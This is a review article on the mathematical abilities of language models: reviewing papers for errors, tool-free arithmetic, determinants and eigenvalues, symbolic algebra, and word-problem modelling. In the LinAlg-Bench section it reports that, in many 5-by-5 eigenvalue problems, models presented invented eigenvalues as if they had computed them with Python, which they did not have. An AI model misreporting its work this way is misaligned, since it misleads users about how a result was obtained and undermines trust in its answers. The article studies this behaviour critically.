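In one paper, a theorem gives the error of a numerical method as proportional to *h*⁴, where *h* is the step size, but working out the formula gives *h*³. Halving the step would cut the error by a factor of 8, not 16. A model can find this mistake by redoing the calculation. Another paper claims a faster kind of convergence than it proves. To catch this, a reviewer has to notice that a sentence doesn't match a theorem, because no calculation is wrong. Perhaps that is why models missed so many overstated claims of this kind.

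A faulty algorithm can also be hard to spot by reading. One paper uses a random process to simulate a quantity that must never be negative. The process starts at zero, and at any later time it is negative with probability one half.

Each model reviewed each paper once. Most ran at their highest reasoning setting, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini-3.8-Flash ran at medium, which may have reduced their performance.

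| Model | All issues found | Serious issues found, of 47 | Papers with every listed issue found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 45 | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 39 | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 38 | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 37 | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 42 | 17.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8% | 32 | 17.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL | 36.8% | 30 | 14.0% |
| K2-Horizon-375B-A23B | 35.7% | 26 | 12.0% |
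| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5% | 27 | 9.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.7% | 27 | 8.5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 21.6% | 25 | 6.0% |

Every model found a larger share of the serious issues than of all issues, and GPT-6 Astra missed only two serious ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about 54% of all issues but had different strengths. GPT-5.6 Sol found 55% of the issues in algorithms, compared with only 29% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was better at spotting exaggerated claims in the text.

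The models are worse at describing errors than at finding them. Under a stricter count, a model must give an error's exact severity and type and, if the error concerns a theorem or lemma, name the right one. GPT-6 Astra's score falls from 77.4% to 42.0% under this count, and it reviews only 12% of the papers perfectly. An author can't rely on the model's severity labels to decide which errors to look at first.

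An answer key based on corrections leaves out errors that nobody has noticed. If those are harder to find, the scores overstate the share of a paper's errors that a model would catch. The corrected versions are also public, so a model may have seen some of them in training.

### The advantage of a long list

MathErrataBench measures error detection but not false alarms. An objection that matches nothing in the answer key could be mistaken, or it could point to a real error that the authors never corrected, so the benchmark doesn't penalise it. False objections therefore don't lower a reviewer's score, as they would under balanced F1.

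This favours models that report more issues. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 per paper and the other models between 2 and 7, while the answer key has an average of 3.6. If each reported issue can match only one in the answer key, a model that reports two per paper can match at most 400 of the 717 in the answer key, or 56%.

GPT-6 Astra matched about 2.8 issues per paper, and roughly 12 of its objections per paper matched nothing. Some of these may well be real errors, but no one has counted how many. The model's lead of 23 percentage points over GPT-5.6 Sol therefore reflects some mix of detecting errors better and objecting more readily. Limiting every model to the same number of objections would help separate the two.

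Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged which objections matched the answer key. It comes from the same company as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and *K2-Horizon* does not test whether Luna favours them.

### How often objections are wrong

Counting false alarms requires someone to judge objections to unaltered papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) did this alongside a test with planted errors, using four copies each of 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 on machine learning. One copy was left unaltered, and the other three each received four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the body.

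The 357 planted errors, 87 of them mathematical, were subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle mathematical error might be a flipped sign on a minor term, a clear one might be a missing normalising factor, and a blatant one might make the units of an equation absurd.

The test covered twelve review systems. Some were run separately with a one-sentence request for a referee report and with a 978-line set of instructions. The table below gives the percentage of planted mathematical errors that each system found. Claude Code, a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.7, could run programs and computer algebra, while the other three models in the table had no such tools.

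| System | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.8 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 91.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.5 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 45.2 | 11.1 | 62.2 |
| Claude Code | 19.0 | 71.4 | 24.4 | 71.1 |

Each field had about 45 mathematical errors, so most of these figures are uncertain by at least ±10 percentage points. Still, the prompt clearly made a large difference to every system except GPT-5.5. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code with the short prompt just read the paper and replied, although it could have run code. With the long prompt, it wrote programs to test the paper's claims and found significantly more mathematical errors than Claude Opus 4.7 did alone. It had no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, which contain fewer equations.

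On the clean copies, mathematical objections proved the least reliable kind. Across the stronger systems, the audit judged 30% of them false on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections. They accounted for half of all false alarms. Yet most systems had an overall false-alarm share below 10%, so mathematical objections must have been a small minority of the total. (These are shares of the objections raised, unlike the false-alarm rates for proofs.)

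The 30% and 67% figures depend heavily on the judge. One of the twelve systems, Skepthical, is the team's own, and its mathematics module was used to classify mathematical objections as false, including Skepthical's own. The module combines language models with software that tests equations and units, which works for objections to formulas but is less suited to complaints that a step lacks justification. The only human check covered one paper and concerned the detection of planted errors, not false alarms.

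Human judges rated an earlier checker more favourably. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 mistakes that a checker built on GPT-5 had reported in published papers. They confirmed 83.2% of them, which leaves 53 false reports. The same checker then reviewed 2,500 machine-learning papers and reported an average of 4.7 mistakes in each, 54% of them mathematical. If the 316 reports had the same mix, about 171 were mathematical, and at most 31% of those were false, even if all 53 false reports were mathematical.

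That upper limit is close to the astrophysics figure in the audit and less than half the machine-learning figure. The two studies used different systems and papers, and the GPT-5 checker was designed to report only objective mistakes. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that the 67% figure applies to models in general, though it doesn't justify accepting a mathematical objection without checking it.

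Users of these systems notice bad objections. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online and collected votes on its comments from 1,360 reviews. The comments received 1.44 favourable votes for every unfavourable one, and the most common complaints were about false alarms and trivial criticisms.

### Combining different systems

Different systems catch different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

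Combining models also finds more errors on the other benchmarks. Six models running OpenAIReview together caught 83.3% of the planted errors, compared with 71.6% for GPT-5.5 alone. On MathErrataBench, GPT-6 Astra found 555 of the listed issues and all eleven models together found 645. But several weaker models together can still find fewer issues than one stronger model, as the six models with publicly available weights did when they found 526 between them to GPT-6 Astra's 555.

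All these totals count an error as caught if any system reported it. Someone using the combined list would also have to deal with every system's false alarms, which the totals don't account for.

### Counterexamples

The work needed to check an objection depends on its form. For example, the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards fails at *n* = 40, where the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41. Anyone can confirm that with one multiplication, without knowing how someone found the counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about every case. The formula does give primes for the first forty values, 0 to 39, but a person who had tried only those would have learned very little about the claim.

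MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics, applied this idea to recent papers. Gehrunger, one of the researchers, describes the study in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The team had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of each paper and look for explicit counterexamples to them. A further step verified each counterexample and classified its severity. The first 656 papers appeared on arXiv between January 2025 and July 2026:

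| Most serious finding | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% |
| Wording that is literally false, though the intention is clear | 27.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% |
| A central claim that needs reworking | 5.9% |

The model reported a counterexample to the literal wording of a main theorem in almost two-thirds of the papers, but a major error in only about one in seventeen. A counterexample may show only that the theorem's wording doesn't exclude a trivial case. Someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether the counterexample satisfies the theorem's conditions and whether it matters.

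A search for counterexamples also misses errors in the proofs of true theorems, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez describes such an error in one of his own papers. According to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, the proof of one theorem described certain objects incorrectly, but the theorem still seemed to hold with the right description. His co-author had noticed the same problem months earlier.

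That paper was one of a few dozen that Castillo-Ramirez checked with AI. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. Some were counterexamples to published theorems. This is encouraging but weak evidence about how reliable such flags are in general. If only 55% of them were correct, all five would still be correct about one time in twenty.

His main argument is that he needs only minutes to confirm a problem when given a specific case in which a lemma fails, such as *n* = 2, but checking all the proofs in a paper could take him weeks. He therefore suggests that journals run an AI check on each submission and have referees examine any concrete objections. Such a check can be useful even if it misses many errors, because referees can quickly confirm the ones it finds.

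When the AI finds nothing, there is no reported error to check. Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes it missed in the other papers, and finding out would take the weeks of work that the check was supposed to save. The MathErrataBench results suggest that misses are common. Even GPT-6 Astra, which reports long lists of issues, missed at least one of the benchmark's listed issues in 54% of the papers. It did much better on serious issues, so an author learns more when that model raises no serious objection than when it raises no minor one. But this result is based on only 47 issues, mostly from one branch of mathematics.

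A drop in the number of errors found is just as hard to interpret. MathArena also searched 137 papers from August and September 2026, and the share with a major error fell from 5.9% to 1.5%. That is two papers, compared with about eight at the earlier rate. Proofs and Prompts offers two explanations. The papers may contain fewer errors, because many mathematicians now run their drafts through a model before posting them. Alternatively, the search may have missed some errors, because more than a quarter of arXiv papers from those months acknowledged the use of AI, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that a model wrote.

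## Arithmetic and symbolic computation without tools

A long calculation tests whether a model can carry out many exact steps in a row. Early studies reported that models were weak at this, but they have improved considerably. In a small test in October 2026, the three strongest models added 100-digit numbers and multiplied 20-digit numbers without error, though they still made mistakes on longer sums. The detailed studies of harder work, such as determinants and integrals, cover older models.

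### Adding long numbers

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, February 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on adding 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." An answer counted as correct if the right total appeared anywhere in it. Even with this lenient marking, every model without code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

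Most of the errors were of two kinds. One was misalignment, in which the model shifts one of the numbers sideways. For example, it treats 347 + 251 as 3,470 + 251 and answers 3,721 instead of 598.

A close-carry error happens when a column adds up to 9 or 10, so that being off by one changes whether there is a carry. In 347 + 251 = 598, the tens column adds up to 9, so nothing carries into the hundreds. A model that carries anyway writes 698. In 341 + 262 = 603, the tens column adds up to 10, and a model that forgets to carry writes 503. People avoid this by adding from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A model that writes only the answer starts with the leftmost digit, which may depend on carries from columns it has not yet written.

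Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a shifted sum, which would rarely happen by chance. They counted an error as close-carry if the first wrong digit was off by one in the direction a wrong carry would produce and the column to its right added up to 9 or 10. Together, the two kinds accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close-carry errors, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers.

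Some of the misalignment seems to come from the way models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits digits into groups of three from the left, so a nine-digit number fills three tokens exactly, but a ten-digit number needs a fourth token for its last digit. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned numbers, they most often shifted them by three places, whereas the Gemini models, which appear to use one token per digit, usually shifted them by one. The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so the problem may be mixing long and short tokens rather than using long ones.

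The two kinds of error need different checks. Casting out nines replaces each number with the sum of its digits and repeats this until one digit remains. For 347 and 251, this gives 5 and 8, whose sum, 13, reduces to 4. The correct total, 598, also reduces to 4, but 698 reduces to 5, so the check catches the wrong carry. It misses the misaligned answer, 3,721, which also reduces to 4. Checking the size of the answer catches that error, because two three-digit numbers can't add up to more than 1,998.

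### How the risk grows with length

Suppose a calculation has *n* risky steps, and the model gets each one wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the first step right with probability 1 − *p*, the first two with probability (1 − *p*)², and all of them with probability:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

When two random 100-digit numbers are added, about 19 columns have digits that add up to 9 or 10, so the sum has about 19 close carries. If the model gets 2% of them wrong and makes no other errors, its chance of a correct answer is 0.98¹⁹, or about 68%. To get 99% of such sums right, it must get no more than about one close carry in 1,900 wrong.

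Bie and colleagues tested the assumption of independence on sums with exactly 15 close carries. They chose *p* for each model to match its overall error rate, then compared where the first error fell with where the formula predicted. The predictions were often good, especially for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, but several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

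Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that the assumption that errors are independent fit their results poorly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with reasoning switched on, on eight kinds of repetitive task, such as arithmetic and reversing a list. In their account, the model makes a tiny error in processing each token. These errors tend to be in the same direction because the tokens are so alike, and the model writes a wrong token only when their total passes a threshold.

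Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and a number *q* that roughly counts the wrong tokens competing with the right one. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

Here *c* is the length of the task. The table compares this with the formula for independent errors, with *r* chosen so that both give 68% at 100 digits.

| Digits in each number | Independent errors | Errors that build up to a threshold |
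|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 83% | 99% |
| 100 | 68% | 68% |
| 200 | 46% | 25% |

If errors are independent, a model that often fails at 100 digits will also make a fair number of mistakes at 50, so mistakes on shorter problems are some warning of failures on longer ones. If errors instead build up to a threshold, a model can be nearly perfect at 50 digits and still often fail at 100.

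Across about 200,000 prompts, Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted most of the data well but failed completely in one case. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Bie and colleagues kept the number of close carries fixed, so they tested where carry errors occur within a sum, not how accuracy changes with length. They also excluded misalignment from that test, and a single misalignment can spoil a whole answer. Carry errors could therefore be nearly independent even if a model's overall accuracy follows a different curve.

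### Errors in multiplication

Errors in multiplication follow other patterns. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems of up to three digits by four, again asking only for the answer. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right. Its wrong digits in the tens column were off by an even amount 92.7% of the time (for example, 7 instead of 9), compared with about 44% for random wrong digits. In the highest columns of the largest products, most wrong digits were off by one, which suggests mistakes in carrying.

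The Llama and Gemma models tested showed no such preference for even errors, so it is probably peculiar to some Qwen models. It matters more to users that Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Many people check a multiplication with a rough estimate, which would miss most errors of that size.

### The newest models

Much better models have since replaced those in the February study. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested ten language models on 31 October 2026, using 220 problems, with 20 sums or products at each length. The models could reason for up to 32,768 tokens before answering, and the published set-up includes no calculator. The table shows how many answers were exactly right for the four best models and for gpt-oss-120b, an older open model.

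| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits, of 60 | Sums of 300 digits, of 20 | Sums of 1,000 digits, of 20 | Products of 2 to 20 digits, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

The top three models made no errors on sums of up to 100 digits or on any of the products. Each model did 180 of these problems, so its true error rate on this mix is probably below 2%. Part of the improvement since February comes from letting the models write out their working, which the February prompt did not encourage. But gpt-oss-120b could also write out its working and still got only 10 of the 20 sums of 100 digits right, so the models themselves must have improved too.

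Gemini 4 Argon failed 13 of the longer sums, nine of them because it ran out of tokens, which is easy to notice. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 always finished well within the token limit. Together they gave seven wrong answers, which looked just like their correct ones but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. Each model answered each problem only once, so a difference of one or two correct answers doesn't show that one model is better.

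Such rare, invisible errors matter when someone needs an exact result. In *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026) describe guaranteed exactness as the main attraction of traditional algebra software and doubt that most users would give it up for a model that is merely very accurate.

Mohsenvand's own system shows what such a guarantee requires. Sketchpad is a model with 0.8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, that does pencil-and-paper arithmetic. At each step it receives only three cells of a worksheet and writes the next digit and carry, and an ordinary program then moves it to the next cells. There are only 2,446 possible inputs, and the trained model handles all of them correctly. In the formula above, *p* is therefore exactly zero, and the chance of a correct answer is 1 at any length, provided that the surrounding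 program is also correct. Sketchpad got all 220 problems right, whereas the same model got 23 right before this training.

Testing can't give this kind of guarantee for a model that rereads its own earlier working. Mohsenvand proves that for any finite set of tests, some possible model of this kind passes them all and then fails on a longer problem. No list of correct answers can therefore rule out that GPT-6.1 Sol will fail in this way, though the proof doesn't show that it will.

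*Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey published in August (Ni, 2026), claims that frontier models routinely fail at elementary tasks such as adding large whole numbers, comparing 9.11 with 9.9, and working with fractions. Much of the research it reviews dates from 2025 or earlier, and Mohsenvand's test shows that the claim about addition is no longer true of the best models. The test did not include decimals or fractions, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the claim still holds.

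### Determinants and eigenvalues

A determinant is a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, or matrix. The determinant of a 2-by-2 matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* is *ad* − *bc*. Cofactor expansion, one method for larger matrices, multiplies each entry in the top row by the determinant of the smaller matrix left after deleting that entry's row and column, then alternately adds and subtracts the results. With this method, a 3-by-3 determinant requires three 2-by-2 determinants, a 4-by-4 requires 12, and a 5-by-5 requires 60.

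An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number by which the matrix scales some nonzero vector without moving it off its line. To find the eigenvalues by hand, one usually calculates a determinant that contains an unknown, then solves the resulting equation.

Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026), in *LinAlg-Bench*, tested ten models on 660 matrix problems, 220 for each of three sizes. They asked the models to show their working, switched off all tools, and ran each problem once. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two hardest tasks. (It uses the names of the versions that actually ran, which for Gemini and DeepSeek differ slightly from the study's labels.)

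| Model | Determinant, 3 by 3 | 4 by 4 | 5 by 5 | Eigenvalues, 3 by 3 | 4 by 4 | 5 by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96 | 98 | 90 | 80 | 23 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 94 | 74 | 97 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 54 | 87 | 27 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 100 | 94 | 36 | 87 | 13 | 0 |
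| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 78 | 12 | 70 | 17 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 86 | 4 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92 | 26 | 0 | 63 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 22 | 0 | 43 | 17 | 0 |

Every model calculated nearly all the 3-by-3 determinants correctly, but scores on the 5-by-5 determinants ranged from 0 to 100%. A test with only small matrices would have made GPT-4o look almost as good as OpenAI o1.

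Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 6 of the 50 determinants right, but it multiplied two 5-by-5 matrices correctly in all 20 problems, each of which takes 125 multiplications. The amount of arithmetic therefore doesn't explain the drop. Each entry in a matrix product is a short, separate calculation, while a determinant requires the model to keep track of signs and combine many intermediate results into one number.

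Suppose that errors are independent, that a model uses cofactor expansion, and that each 2-by-2 determinant is equally likely to go wrong. A 5-by-5 determinant has five times as many of these steps as a 4-by-4, so a model's accuracy on it should be roughly its 4-by-4 accuracy raised to the fifth power. This predicts 90% for Qwen3-235B and 73% for DeepSeek-V3.2, close to their actual scores of 90% and 74%. But it also predicts 73% for Mistral Large and 47% for Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 36% and 4%, so having more chances to make the same errors can't explain their declines.

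The kinds of error changed too. Agarwal and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify all 1,156 wrong answers by the first thing that went wrong. From 3 by 3 to 5 by 5, sign errors fell from a third of wrong answers to 17%, while abandoned or invented calculations rose from 17% to 47%. Gemini was one of the ten models tested, but its classifications matched human labels on 92.6% of a sample of 593 answers.

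Eigenvalue problems account for at least 205 of the roughly 312 invented answers for 5 by 5 matrices. In those 205 cases, the model set up the right equation, wrote that it was complicated, and then presented eigenvalues as if it had used Python or another program, though it had no such program available.

Invented eigenvalues can also pass a simple check. The eigenvalues of a matrix always add up to its trace, the sum of the entries on its main diagonal. The matrix with rows 2, 1 and 1, 2 has trace 4 and eigenvalues 1 and 3. A model that guessed 0 and 4 would match the trace, although both numbers are wrong. In this small example, a second check would expose the guess, because the eigenvalues must multiply to the determinant, which is 3, and 0 × 4 is 0. Among 20 guesses that Agarwal and colleagues examined, 9 matched the trace and 17 were of a plausible size.

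### Whether a better method helps

Gaussian elimination takes far fewer operations than cofactor expansion to calculate a large determinant. It subtracts multiples of one row from another until every entry below the main diagonal is zero. The determinant is then the product of the diagonal entries, apart from a possible change of sign. OpenAI o1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got every 5-by-5 determinant right, mostly used elimination, while the models that failed mostly used cofactor expansion.

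Agarwal and colleagues therefore told five of the models that had used expansion to switch to elimination, but this hardly helped. On problems they had previously failed, Mistral Large got 26.9% right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 5.3% (1 of 19), and the other three stayed at or near zero. Most of the calculations went wrong at the third or fourth step, when the models first had to use fractions from earlier steps, and a single wrong fraction made the later steps wrong too.

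Agarwal and colleagues conclude that long chains of dependent steps are harder for a model than a larger number of independent steps. The experiment supports this, but elimination replaced whole numbers with fractions as well as making the steps more dependent. Testing one of the versions of elimination that use only whole numbers would help to separate the two effects. The result does show that the successful models' choice of method doesn't fully explain their success.

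The scores also depend on how the problem is written. In a separate comparison using 5-by-5 matrices, GPT-5.2 solved 14 of 30 problems when the matrices were written in LaTeX typesetting code, and 26 or 27 when they were written as a plain grid or list. Mistral Large did better with LaTeX. The 54% in the table therefore partly reflects how GPT-5.2 handles one notation. Most of the models were also limited to 8,192 tokens per answer, a quarter of what Mohsenvand allowed for plain addition.

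### Small changes to algebra problems

The third kind of calculation is manipulating formulas. Frieder and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT could not reliably integrate *x*²/2. Two years later, the best models solved most university-level integrals, limits and differential equations, but they still made mistakes when a problem was changed slightly.

*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) starts with 100 such problems and generates variants that require essentially the same method. For example, it turns the integral of *x*²*e*ˣ into the integral of *x*²*e*^(*Fx*), where *F* is a constant. Someone who can solve the first can solve the second by substituting *t* = *Fx*. Other variants replace the constants with numbers of up to ten digits. A third group inserts expressions that always equal 1, such as sin²(*Ax*) + cos²(*Ax*), which leave the answer unchanged.

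The first version of the test had 17,092 problems, according to a summary by Ramanujan Machine, the research group behind it. An enlarged version, published in 2026, has 35,368. The following table shows the percentage of problems in the enlarged version that some of the models answered correctly without using code.

| Model | Original problems | Constants added | Numbers added | Disguised 1s added | All problems |
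|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 53.4 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 79 | 65.6 | 59.8 | 39.8 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 16.8 |

The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini fell least when the problems were changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash was only 8 points behind Gemini 2.5 Flash on the original problems, but 24 points behind on the whole test. The average score across all 18 configurations in the study fell from 74.6% on the original problems to 46.8% on the whole test. For the 13 that could not run code, the averages work out to 70.2% and 42.8%.

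More than half of the 35,368 problems contain disguised 1s, so the overall scores depend heavily on this one type of change. Some of these are very long formulas that no textbook would set, but Shalyt and colleagues include them because similar clutter can arise in a real derivation.

They interpret the drop as a sign that most models rely on memorised patterns. Their best evidence comes from the simplest change, which puts the number 1 wherever a constant could go. This lengthens some formulas by only 3 or 4% and doesn't change the mathematics, yet in some cases it cut a model's success rate by half or more. The models could also simplify each disguised 1 correctly when they saw it alone.

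The larger drops are weaker evidence of memorisation, because many of the variants are harder. The model has to carry an added constant through every line of the working, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. Even SymPy, an exact algebra program, solved only 39.2% of the full set. Shalyt and colleagues also gave three models the original problem and its answer along with the variant. This helped two of them a great deal on the variants with added 1s, but it raised scores by only 2 to 7 points on more complex variants, so seeing the original answer is evidently not enough to solve those.

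Training in formal proof brought DeepSeek-Prover-V2 almost no benefit in symbolic calculation. The model was developed from the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3 to write computer-checkable proofs, and it outperformed DeepSeek-V3 on one test of such proofs. On ASyMOB, however, it scored 46.3% against 45.4% for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek-R1 beat it in every category.

The enlarged test appeared in 2026, but the models it covers date from 2025 or earlier. The GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 generations may well do better, as they do at arithmetic. However, Mohsenvand's tests of sums and products don't measure how well these models handle an integral with five extra constants or the eigenvalues of a 5-by-5 matrix.

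## Turning a real-world problem into mathematics

A model can do every calculation correctly and still give the wrong answer to a practical question. Suppose 1,128 people need to travel by bus, and each bus holds 36. Dividing gives 31.33, but 31 buses would leave 12 people without a seat, so the answer is 32.

Researchers in mathematics education describe this kind of work as a modelling cycle. Authors divide it up differently, but a common version has six steps:

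- Understand the situation: 1,128 people have to get somewhere by bus.
- Simplify it: assume that everyone turns up, every seat is usable and each bus makes one trip.
- Formulate it mathematically: divide 1,128 by 36.
- Solve: the result is 31.33.
- Interpret the result: the number of buses must be whole, so round up to 32.
- Validate the answer: 32 buses have 1,152 seats, which is enough, and 31 have only 1,116.

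It is a cycle because the modeller may have to return to an earlier step after the last one. For example, if each bus has time to make two trips, the assumption about trips was wrong and 16 buses are enough.

Recent studies have produced conflicting evidence on the common claim that language models are weak at turning situations into mathematics, which would place their difficulties in the first half of the cycle. The results differ partly because the studies use very different kinds of problem.

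### Word problems that need common sense

School word problems test the cycle on a small scale. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) separates standard problems, which need only arithmetic on the given numbers, from problems where that approach fails. In one of the latter, Steve has four planks of 2.5 metres and needs to know how many 1-metre planks he can get out of them. Dividing the total length gives 10, but each plank yields only two, so the answer is 8. Four 2.5-litre containers of water would fill ten 1-litre bottles, however, so the numbers alone don't determine the right calculation.

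The researchers tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, on 287 problems. Each model tried each problem five times. The published set-up mentions no tools. One researcher marked all 7,175 answers by hand.

The newer models were almost perfect on standard problems. The reasoning model o3 solved all 213 of them on every attempt. It also got full marks on 20 problems from PISA, an international school test. On average, 15-year-olds solve 41% of those 20 problems.

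The models did worse on 39 classic problems from research on how children make sense of mathematics. Nearly all of these either need some real-world knowledge, like the planks problem, or have no meaningful answer. In the best-known problem with no meaningful answer, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the solver has to find the captain's age. GPT-3.5-turbo gave acceptable answers 51.3% of the time, o3 79.5% and GPT-5 80.0%. In 25 attempts at one problem, the only correct answer came from GPT-5.

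Across the whole test, o3 took proper account of the real situation in 85% of its answers to problems that required it, compared with 47% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Impossible problems were harder for the models. They usually declined to guess the captain's age but often missed subtler faults, and o3 calculated an answer to impossible problems 29% of the time. In another answer, o3 multiplied $275 by 1,181 weeks to find Lewis's savings over a harvest season, without pointing out that 1,181 weeks is more than 22 years.

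The results of Strohmaier and colleagues support the claim that newer models tend to calculate whenever the text seems to supply all the numbers they need. Strohmaier and colleagues conclude more broadly that models don't make sense of word problems at all, and that a program that predicts tokens goes straight from the words to an answer without forming any picture of the situation. But a model that always ignored the situation would fail nearly every problem like the planks one, and o3 got most of them right. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to calculate by presenting the task as a mathematical word problem. Strohmaier and colleagues expect that models would do better if prompted to check the context.

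The test also revealed a fault in SVAMP, a popular benchmark. Of 100 problems drawn at random, 17 had an unrealistic context and another 9 were impossible. If the answer key gives a number for an impossible problem, it rewards models that don't notice the flaw. On this sample, o3 gave acceptable answers 91.6% of the time, slightly less than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini at 93.2%. Since o3 solved every standard problem, all its unacceptable answers were to the 26 unrealistic or impossible ones.

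### Problems with a faulty premise

*From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers* (Rahman, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models only on impossible problems. GPT-4 altered valid competition problems to make them unsolvable, and human reviewers confirmed that 363 of the results were faulty.

In a similar illustrative problem, eight pounds of feathers and two ounces of gold cost $932, and so do fourteen pounds of feathers and three ounces of gold. The task is to find the cost of five pounds of feathers and five ounces of gold. Buying more of both should cost more, so the question is flawed. GPT-4-Turbo answered $5,825, which correctly solves the two equations but implies that gold costs $1,398 an ounce and feathers cost minus $233 a pound. Checking the individual prices would have exposed the flaw.

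Without a hint, the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, noticed the fault in 33% of the problems, and Llama-3-70B noticed it in 7%. When Rahman and colleagues hinted that the problem might be faulty, these figures rose to 96% and 79%. The increase suggests that the models could find many of the faults once they looked for them, although every problem in the set was faulty, so a model that just agreed with the hint would have scored 100%.

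The models date from 2024, and the test was deliberately hard, because Rahman and colleagues kept only problems whose faults GPT-4 had failed to notice by itself. The 33% is therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would miss a faulty premise. The effect of the hint is more useful to know, since anyone can ask a model whether a question makes sense before asking for the answer.

### A whole modelling contest

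Kumar, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that neither exam-style problems nor theorem proving can test modelling properly. The China Postgraduate Mathematical Contest in Modeling comes closer. Participants get a problem several pages long, often with data, and must write a full report. Several approaches may be valid. Only about 1 to 1.5% of participants win gold.

In *How Far Are We?* (April 2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues had language models write reports on 97 problems from this contest. One problem involves tracking moving targets by radar. The model has to convert the radar readings to common coordinates, estimate each target's position and speed, match each reading to a target, and predict where the targets will go.

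The researchers divided each problem into subtasks like these and scored each subtask at seven stages:

| Stage | What the report has to do |
|---|---|
| Problem identification | Recognise what the task requires |
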